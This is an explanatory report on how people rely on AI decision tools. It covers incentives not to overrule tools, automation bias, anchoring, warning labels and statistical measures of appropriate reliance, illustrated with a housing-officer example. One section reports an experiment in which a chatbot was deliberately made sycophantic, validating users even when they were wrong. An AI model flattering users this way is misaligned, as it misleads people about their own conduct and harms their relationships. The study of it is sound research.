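An employer can make checking more or less of a burden for staff without changing the AI system. Suppose the housing officer has sixty files left on Thursday afternoon. Spending two minutes checking each one would take her two hours. If her manager counts completed files but never looks for wrong refusals, checking makes her look slower, and she gets no credit for the errors she catches.

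Rules about overriding the tool give her another reason to follow it. Suppose she has checked a file and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the tool is wrong. If she cared only about making the right decision, and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, she would overrule it. But suppose her manager would blame her four times as much for wrongly overruling the tool as for wrongly following it. Her expected blame is then 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units if she follows it and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units if she overrules it, so she can expect less blame for confirming a recommendation she believes is probably wrong.

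With blame divided in this way, she should overrule the tool only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. Having to justify overruling it in writing would raise the threshold further. The opposite incentive produces underreliance. If she were blamed four times as much for following a wrong recommendation as for overruling a right one, she would have reason to reject any recommendation with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, including many that were right.

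There is less direct evidence about blame than about the time and effort of checking. Pal and colleagues cite research in legal and organisational settings in which people's reliance varied more with social pressure to account for their decisions than with their measured trust. They also mention shifting responsibility for errors as a motive for relying on AI, much like that of the judge in Eckhardt and colleagues' example.

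Officials in Poland's labour offices criticised a profiling system but rarely overruled it. In 2014, the offices began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, Jędrzej Niklas (2019) reports that 44 per cent of the offices called the system useless in their everyday work. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Niklas attributes the low rate to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

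The opinions came from offices and the decisions from individual clerks, so the clerks who accepted the profiles may not have been the ones who disliked the system. A system can also be useless to staff without giving wrong answers, and a low override rate does not prove that nobody was checking. Still, time pressure and fear of supervisors could lead a clerk to accept a profile they doubted. A clerk who relied on the system because they believed it was objective, however, did trust it.

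Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more willing to resist. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate, with help from a tool that calculates a risk score from administrative records. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, workers described pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool. They also said that, among other limitations, it lacked contextual information they had.

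The county's records show that workers acted on such doubts. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Workers could therefore distinguish right from wrong output to some extent, and did not reject the tool across the board.

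*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9 per cent under the workers and would have been 20 per cent under the tool. The workers said that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. The smaller gap shows that they were not just confirming the scores, though it does not by itself mean that their decisions were more accurate.

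The Allegheny workers sometimes had good reason to prefer their own judgement, because a caller could tell them things that the county's records did not contain. They could also question a score without starting a new investigation, because they had already heard the call. The housing officer, by contrast, has to open the applicant's accounts before she has comparable grounds for overruling the tool.

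## How does AI advice influence people who mean to discount it?

Suppose the housing officer decides to ignore the tool for self-employed applicants. She opens an applicant's accounts to judge the case herself, but the tool's recommendation, "refuse", is already at the top of her screen. It may affect which entries she looks at and how suspicious a missing payment seems. The tool would then influence her decision even though she never chose to rely on it.

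Researchers can record where people look and what they answer, but they have a harder time establishing whether people notice the influence of AI advice. Most experiments offer only indirect evidence about this.

### Attention and long reliable runs

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too poorly to notice its failures. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, an officer makes an error of commission when she confirms a wrong refusal even though the applicant's accounts, open in front of her, show that it is wrong.

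In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. A neglected manual task soon goes wrong, whereas a reliable automated task carries on, so people watch the automation less. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. They missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

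Long runs of correct advice can lead overseers to stop checking, because skipping a check usually has no visible consequence. Suppose the housing tool is wrong in 2 per cent of files and opening the accounts always reveals the error. The chance that 30 checks in a row find nothing is .98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. Each clean check makes looking seem unnecessary. Jones and colleagues found that people follow bad advice less when they promptly learn that it was wrong, but an officer who gradually stops looking gets little such feedback.

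Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Their account helps explain why. Expertise makes the officer better at reading a bank statement once she looks at it, but other work still competes for her attention. An experienced officer may also have seen a longer run of correct recommendations.

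These findings describe how people monitored a system, but don't show whether they were aware of their own lapses. An operator who has not looked at the engine display for ten minutes may know that. Records of eye movements are also limited, because a person can look straight at a piece of evidence without taking it in.

*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* argues that self-reports and reliance scores do not establish on their own whether people notice an AI system's errors, and proposes measuring visual attention as well. In its first experiment, the difficulty of classifying an image changed how people distributed their attention but not their total amount of attention. A shift in attention may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than suspicion of the AI.

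### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer or figure a person sees to pull later judgements towards it. It can change both which evidence people seek and how they weigh what they find. An officer who has seen an AI recommendation to refuse may look for undeclared income and stop when she finds something that resembles it. She may also interpret an irregular month as concealment, while a colleague who has not seen the recommendation might interpret it as seasonal work.

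Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured the effect of reading AI summaries of Amazon reviews before or after customer reviews. They asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, then the other. After each stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers had reversed the meaning of some summaries, for example by describing a camera's fast autofocus as slow.

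The AI summaries changed people's ratings more when shown before the reviews than after them. People in both orders had the same kinds of information by the final rating, so the order itself made a difference. The experiment did not record how people read the reviews, so it does not show whether those who had already seen a summary read them less carefully or gave them less weight.

Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people saw them before or after the AI recommendation. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. An overseer who sees an AI recommendation first may therefore still change her mind when she reads the underlying evidence, at least if it is as easy to read as a product review. Hiding the recommendation until she has decided may not help, because people who made their own choice first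 in Spillner and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong predictions.

Partial discounting also leaves room for influence. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of two colours in a display, showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise their own. Some people gave less weight to a machine estimate that was far from theirs, and some gave it more. The most common response was to average the two, whatever the distance between them:

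revised estimate = own estimate + w × (machine's estimate − own estimate)

Suppose someone's own estimate is 50 and they give the machine's recommendation a weight of 0.3. A recommendation of 60 moves them to 53, and a recommendation of 90 moves them to 62. If the recommendation of 90 is badly wrong, they have discounted it by 70 per cent and still moved 12 points in the wrong direction. Discounting advice by a fixed proportion therefore limits the harm from small errors much better than the harm from large ones.

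Advice can also affect whether people commit to an answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people suspended judgement less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to suspend judgement, with or without the advice. In one of the studies, people also asked for the advice much less often when money was at stake, so they had some control over their exposure to it.

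AI advice can still influence people after it is removed. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 100 people classified images with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type, while 99 others worked alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the first group continued to make more errors on that type than those who had worked alone. They could no longer be deferring to a recommendation on the screen, but they may have consciously learned a false rule from the AI's earlier answers. The result is therefore better evidence that the influence lasts than that it goes unnoticed.

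### What people say influenced them

Doubts about people's accounts of their own decisions usually rest on *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people know what they have concluded but often have little access to the process that led them there. When asked for reasons, they give an explanation that seems plausible to them, which is sometimes correct.

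When an officer says she refused an application because of a bank statement, she may be right, or she may be giving a sensible reason for a decision that the AI tool's recommendation had already shaped.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of "unrecognized reliance", their term for people underestimating the influence of AI summaries. When participants ranked the product description, the AI summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been, they consistently placed the reviews above the summary, even though the summary sometimes had more influence on their ratings.

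The comparison is indirect because helpfulness is not the same as influence. A shopper could find a vague, negative summary unhelpful and still know that it had put them off. A more direct test would ask people how much the summary had changed their rating and compare their answers with the actual change.

In other research, people recognised the influence of AI advice and were still affected by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared AI advice personalised through its style with advice personalised through the context it used. People found the contextual kind easier to detect and acknowledged that it had influenced them. Participants who rated their expertise as low reported more influence and also showed more in their behaviour. Those who considered themselves more expert changed their positions less, although they expressed more moral trust in the AI. So self-reports of influence can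 be roughly accurate, and people who are still influenced may have noticed it.

People can also rate advice more highly than its effect on their behavior warrants. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots significantly more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Advice could still have influenced individuals, since it could push some donations up and others down. But anyone predicting overall donations from the ratings would have wrongly expected a difference.

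### Telling people to be sceptical

Telling people to be careful might reduce the influence of AI advice if that influence persists partly because they are not on their guard. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested this in *Interacting with fallible AI*, with 131 people in four experiments at Paderborn University, two in a laboratory and two online. In one task, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by colour, proportions and curves. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

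Everyone first classified 216 images alone. Between one and ten days later, they repeated the task with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers set its accuracy at 90 per cent for the first three blocks of 24 images, lowered it to 75, 60 and then 45 per cent over the next three, and returned it to 90 per cent for the last three. The best performers earned a bonus.

Before the second session, the researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. They encouraged the neutral group to use the AI's classifications. They told the sceptical group that human intuition was a useful guide to possible errors. They also told this group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

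The published counts give the following results, including each group's accuracy when working alone.

| | Sceptical instruction (61 people) | Neutral instruction (70 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy working alone | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy with advice | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Agreement rate when advice was right | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Agreement rate when advice was wrong | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Switch rate when advice was right | 74.4% | 74.0% |
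| Switch rate when advice was wrong | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points in the sceptical group and 13 in the neutral group. Peters and Scharlau's main measure was d′, which measures how well people tell two categories apart, regardless of any general preference for one answer. It rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group (95 per cent interval 0.78 to 0.93) and by 0.89 in the neutral group (0.82 to 0.95). Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they more accurately describe no change, with a small tendency towards worse performance. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the four experiments.

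A closer analysis suggests why the instruction did not help overall. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice, a statistically reliable difference. They may also have suffered slightly less from wrong advice, but chance could explain that difference. If the instruction had any effect, it made people a little more reluctant to accept advice without making them better at spotting errors.

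Wrong advice led to more errors in both groups. On the images where the advice was wrong, the error rate rose from 33 per cent when participants worked alone to 45 per cent with the advice. Right advice reduced the error rate from 34 to 14 per cent. Participants would probably have changed some answers between the sessions even without the advice.

Participants' stated trust in the AI probably fell after its advice got worse, but *Interacting with fallible AI* reports the change inconsistently. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the second session. The paper's results text, discussion and conclusion all say that trust fell and distrust rose. In *AI study shows*, Paderborn University's press release about the experiments, Peters also says that people trusted the AI less once its advice got worse. But the paper's abstract says that trust rose and distrust fell, and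 the signs in its regression tables match the abstract.

On that reading, trust ratings no longer matched behaviour once the AI improved again. Trust did not recover, but performance returned to its earlier level, as did people's own ratings of how much they were using the advice. They apparently kept using an adviser they now trusted less, which was reasonable because its advice was again right nine times in ten.

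The experiments are weak evidence about distrust itself, because the instruction did not clearly change how much people said they trusted or distrusted the AI, and may not have made anyone more sceptical. Differences between individuals give some idea of what real scepticism might do. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (r = .38) but also lost more from wrong advice (r = −.39). People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from right advice.

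### Labels that identify the source

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on labels meant to make people think more critically about what they read. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the rest no label.

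The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, yet the group's support changed by almost the same amount as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95 per cent interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have reduced the messages' effect by up to 1.73 points, or nearly a fifth. Older participants, however, responded less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

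The messages were factually sound, and the label, which described the AI as an expert, had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were. People may therefore have seen nothing to discount, so the result does not show that they discounted the messages and were influenced by them anyway.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults. People thought content with an AI label was less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but the label had no statistically significant effect on their support for the policy.

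Other research has produced mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. People's ratings of an argument's persuasiveness are self-reports, and can differ from the change in opinion that Gallegos and colleagues measured.

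### Warnings about flattery

A label that names a specific fault gives people a better reason for caution. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to be sycophantic by treating whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

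The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but their figures are also consistent with a less dramatic explanation. The explicit warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by only slightly less, 0.08 and 0.09. The effect on one measure was statistically significant and the effect on the other was not, but that does not establish that the effects differ. The intervals for people's belief that they were in the right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the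 smallest effect they cared about. The warnings changed opinions of the chatbot only slightly, so even if lower trust reduced its influence, the reduction would probably be small and hard to detect.

The chatbot's influence may also depend little on how objective people think it is. People who had read a warning felt just as understood and validated as people who had not. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this feeling may be what changes their minds, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

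### Warnings that helped

Stronger warnings have had clearer effects, though the best evidence concerns video, not text. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe or, in the third experiment, a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Some people saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake, an AI-made video of something the person never said. The general warning was that deepfakes exist, and the specific warning was that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share of people who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

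| Video and warning | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, general warning | 82.1% | – |
| Real video, specific (false) warning | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% | – |

The specific warning greatly reduced the deepfake's influence but did not remove it. In each experiment, 45 to 54 per cent of the people who accepted a warning and said that the video was fake still relied on what it showed. Ignorance about the source therefore cannot explain their answers. However, the people and events were all fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some participants treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

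More surprisingly, the general warning lowered judgements of guilt without making people any more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. Asking people only about that belief would therefore have missed this beneficial drop in the video's influence. However, in the second experiment the warnings also made people less likely to believe a real confession.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two experiments in which a deepfake showed a witness making an accusation. The video had less influence when the researchers had undermined the witness's credibility, and a specific warning also partly reduced its influence. But undermining the witness did not make the warning more effective. In one experiment, the warning reduced judgements of guilt more when the witness seemed highly credible, perhaps because the video had more influence to begin with.

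The timing of a warning may matter too. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, before the task. They cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance. But Ibrahim and colleagues' banners also stayed in view, so constant visibility is not enough by itself.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning barely reduced people's errors while they were using the AI, but made them less likely to repeat its mistake afterwards. Participants classified images made of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong recommendations for images that were 60 per cent dark. While the AI was present, people who had read about the risk of error misclassified 32 per cent of these images, compared with 35 per cent for people who had not and 4 per cent for those working unaided. After the researchers removed the AI, the error rates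 were 15, 24 and 6 per cent respectively.

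## How can appropriate reliance be measured?

The housing officer confirmed 196 of the tool's 200 recommendations. To judge whether she relied on it appropriately, her managers would first have to find out which of the 200 were right. That takes some effort in a workplace, whereas researchers running an experiment usually know the right answers beforehand.

Suppose two officers, A and B, each review the same 100 recommendations from an AI tool to grant or refuse an application, and 80 of the recommendations are right.

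| | Tool right (80 cases) | Tool wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 76 | 4 |
| A rejects | 4 | 16 |
| B accepts | 64 | 16 |
| B rejects | 16 | 4 |

Both officers accept 80 recommendations, so both have an agreement rate of 80 per cent. But A makes the right decision in 92 cases (76 + 16) and B in 68 (64 + 4).

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

Two rates describe the officers' mistakes:

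overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

A's overreliance rate is 4/20, or 20 per cent, and A's underreliance rate is 4/80, or 5 per cent. B's rates are 80 and 20 per cent respectively. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, presents the same information instead as how often people accept correct output and catch incorrect output.

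B accepts four in five recommendations whether they are right or wrong, which is no better than accepting 80 at random. The tool alone would have been right in 80 cases, so B's review makes the decisions worse.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how much an agreement rate leaves open. When an AI system is right 80 per cent of the time and a person accepts 80 per cent of its answers, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent. If the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the expected accuracy is

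a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

where a is the share of answers the person accepts and p is the AI's accuracy. For B, this gives .80 × .80 + .20 × .20 = .68.

Some people in real experiments do no better than if they had accepted the AI's answers at random. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67 per cent of the time. One group accepted about 86 per cent of its answers, including roughly 85 per cent of the right ones and 87 per cent of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 61.5 per cent, while accepting the same number at random would have given about 62.5 per cent.

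Final accuracy is the simplest summary measure, but it depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. If the tool were right in 95 per cent of cases and A's two rates stayed the same, A's final accuracy would rise to about 94 per cent, but A would now be doing slightly worse than the tool alone.

A single score can also hide the reason for an improvement. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the share of appropriate decisions equals final accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The higher score is therefore not evidence that explanations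 helped people spot errors.

These figures can all be imprecise when errors are rare. A's overreliance rate is based on only 20 wrong recommendations, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. Luck matters even more in short tests. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts 7 of an AI's 10 answers at random has an 18 per cent chance of beating the AI's accuracy if the AI is right in 7 cases. The chance is 40 per cent if they accept 9 at random and the AI is right in 6 cases.

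### Signal detection

An officer could have a low overreliance rate because she is good at spotting errors or because she rejects almost everything. Signal detection theory, which researchers first applied to tasks such as finding a faint signal in noise, separates these explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong.

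In the standard model, each recommendation gives the officer an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but the impressions vary, and those for right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves. She accepts a recommendation whenever her impression is above some cut-off. Her discrimination, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

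d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 95 per cent becomes about 1.64 and 20 per cent becomes about −0.84. Because A accepted 95 per cent of right recommendations and 20 per cent of wrong ones, A's d′ is about 2.49. B accepted 80 per cent of each, so B's d′ is 0.

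The officer's general tendency to accept depends on where she places the cut-off. The usual measure is

c = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

A negative c indicates a tendency to accept, and a positive c indicates a tendency to reject. The value of c is about −0.40 for A and −0.84 for B.

Suppose A becomes more cautious without getting any better at spotting errors. A now accepts 64 of the 80 right recommendations, down from 76, and 1 of the 20 wrong ones, down from 4. The value of d′ is still 2.49, but c has moved from −0.40 to 0.40. Final accuracy falls from 92 to 83 per cent because A rejects 12 more right recommendations but only 3 more wrong ones.

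The extra caution prevents 3 wrong acceptances but adds 12 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This may well be true if a wrong acceptance leaves a family without housing and a wrong rejection only causes a second review. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) likewise uses a model in which the best cut-off depends on the values assigned to different outcomes. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, and d′ does not take their harm into account at all.

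Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a family of measures called F-scores, which can give more weight to accepting wrong output than to rejecting right output. When the AI is usually right, an inattentive reviewer can still get a high F-score. On the most common version, which weights the two errors equally, A scores .95, and someone who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading them would score .89.

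Separating discrimination from the tendency to accept is also useful when two AI systems seem to work equally well. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst wants before deciding, and so which errors they make, even if their overall performance is the same.

If an officer catches every error, the share of wrong outputs accepted is zero and d′ becomes infinite. Peters and Scharlau avoided this by adding 0.5 to every count. With the same adjustment, A's d′ would be about 2.38. The adjustment matters most when there are few wrong outputs, which is also when an officer is most likely to catch them all by chance.

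### First answers

An officer can have a high d′, like a high agreement rate, without using the tool's recommendations. If she decides every case on her own with 80 per cent accuracy, her decisions will match about 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.68.

The same overlap affects published results. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the rates at which people accepted right and wrong advice correspond to a d′ of about 1.18. But applying the same formula to the answers they had given alone, before seeing any advice, gives a d′ of about 0.85. Much of their apparent skill at judging the advice was skill at the task itself. (The d′ values that Peters and Scharlau report describe how well people classified the images, so they are not comparable with these.)

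Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. They then left out all the cases in which the person and the AI had agreed, and calculated two measures from the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

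relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose A writes down an answer for each of the 100 applications before seeing the tool's recommendation. A and the tool are both right in 70 cases and both wrong in 2. Only the tool is right in 10 cases, and only A is right in 18. After seeing the recommendations, A switches to the tool's answer in 6 of the 10 cases where only the tool is right, and keeps the original answer in 16 of the 18 where only A is right. A's relative AI reliance is therefore 60 per cent, and A's relative self-reliance is about 89 per cent.

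These first answers are consistent with the earlier table, since A still accepts 76 right recommendations (70 + 6) and 4 wrong ones (2 + 2). The tool changed A's mind for the worse in only two of those four cases. In the other two, A had already made the same mistake. An overreliance rate of 20 per cent does not distinguish between these cases, but the difference is important to someone deciding who was responsible for a wrong refusal.

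Researchers have to state the denominator carefully. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz-style questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled people in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they were initially right. By that measure, A's figure would be 2 out of 88, or about 2 per cent. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, which counts only the cases where the advice was wrong, it would be 2 out of 18, or 11 per cent.

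The two relative measures are also easy to misread separately. Someone who never changes an answer has a relative self-reliance of 100 per cent and a relative AI reliance of 0. Someone who changes 30 per cent of their answers at random will score about 70 and 30. If a person's changes don't depend on whether the AI's advice is correct, the two scores should add up to roughly 100 per cent.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, which the researchers had selected so that the AI was right about half the time. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance averaged 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance 71.9 per cent. This means that people switched to the AI's answer in about 30 per cent of cases when it was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong, so they probably didn't change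 their minds often. The researchers, however, took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

Another group saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI's verdict. Their scores were 38.9 and 69.5 per cent, which suggests slightly better discrimination, though the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline statistically significant. Across both groups, people who trusted the AI more switched to its answer more readily whether it was right or wrong, so they had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

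A larger analysis found the same reluctance to switch. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including medical diagnoses and judgements about fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent of cases where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.43, which means they were fairly poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

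Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI system answer independently and a second person decides whenever they disagree. The second approach was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of disagreements where the AI was right, but also in 53 per cent where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than before. These pooled rates suggest that most of the improvement came from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases overall.

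Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can change the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce reliance on wrong advice, or attach people to their first answer so that they ignore correct advice. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, however, it increased acceptance of wrong predictions. In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first accepted fewer AI answers, and their final answers were less accurate.

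In many jobs, people don't record an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. A housing officer, for example, sees it as soon as she opens a file, so requiring her to answer first would change the task being measured. Tejeda and colleagues instead built a statistical model to estimate how people would have answered without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues suggest a similar estimate based on answers from people who worked unaided. Both methods leave the task unchanged, but they replace a recorded first answer with an estimate.

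### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance identify the cases in which people went wrong, but they do not directly show how much accuracy people would gain by relying on the AI more or less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed a method to measure that gain. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare the person's score with the scores of an ideal decision-maker who can choose either the person's first answer or the AI's.

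The method uses four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following whichever is better on average, the person or the AI.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while siding with the AI as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by it:

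reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose each right decision earns A one point. A alone would have scored 88 and the tool 80, so R₀ is 88. An ideal decision-maker would pick the right answer in all 28 disagreements and score 98, missing only the two cases where both were wrong. This would mean switching to the tool's answer 10 times, but A switched only 8 times. The best possible score with 8 switches is 96, and A scored 92.

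A's reliance loss is (98 − 96)/10, or 0.2, and the discrimination loss is (96 − 92)/10, or 0.4. A lost 6 points, 2 by siding with the tool too rarely and 4 by siding with it in the wrong cases. Telling A to rely on the tool a little more could recover at most the 2 points lost by siding with it too rarely.

This separation explains how people in earlier research could seem to rely on an AI both too little and too much. When people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in some of those experiments, most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. People who cannot tell which advice is wrong can make many such mistakes even though accepting more advice would raise their average score.

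Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar accuracy. They sided with the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from siding with it on the wrong questions. A warning to be more sceptical would therefore have helped little unless it also helped them recognise those questions. This is consistent with the weak effect of Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction.

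In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers, so the best policy was to accept almost all of the AI's answers. People who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but the two groups' reliance losses were similar.

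Measuring losses in points also shows when the level of reliance doesn't matter. If A and the tool were equally accurate and neither had any special strengths, it would make no difference how often A sided with the tool. A measure based only on the distance from some ideal reliance level could still indicate a serious problem.

However, the method's results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. The calculation for A assumes they always know which answer is right, but some errors may be impossible to detect from the file. The discrimination loss then includes mistakes that no officer could have avoided. Guo and colleagues make a similarly generous assumption in their main results, and report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases together, supports the same conclusions.

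### No agreed measure

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, published in April 2026, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed way to measure it. They group the studies under three views. Ten studies used the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the AI's advice. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which they call the appropriateness view. Two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on a person was helpful or harmful.

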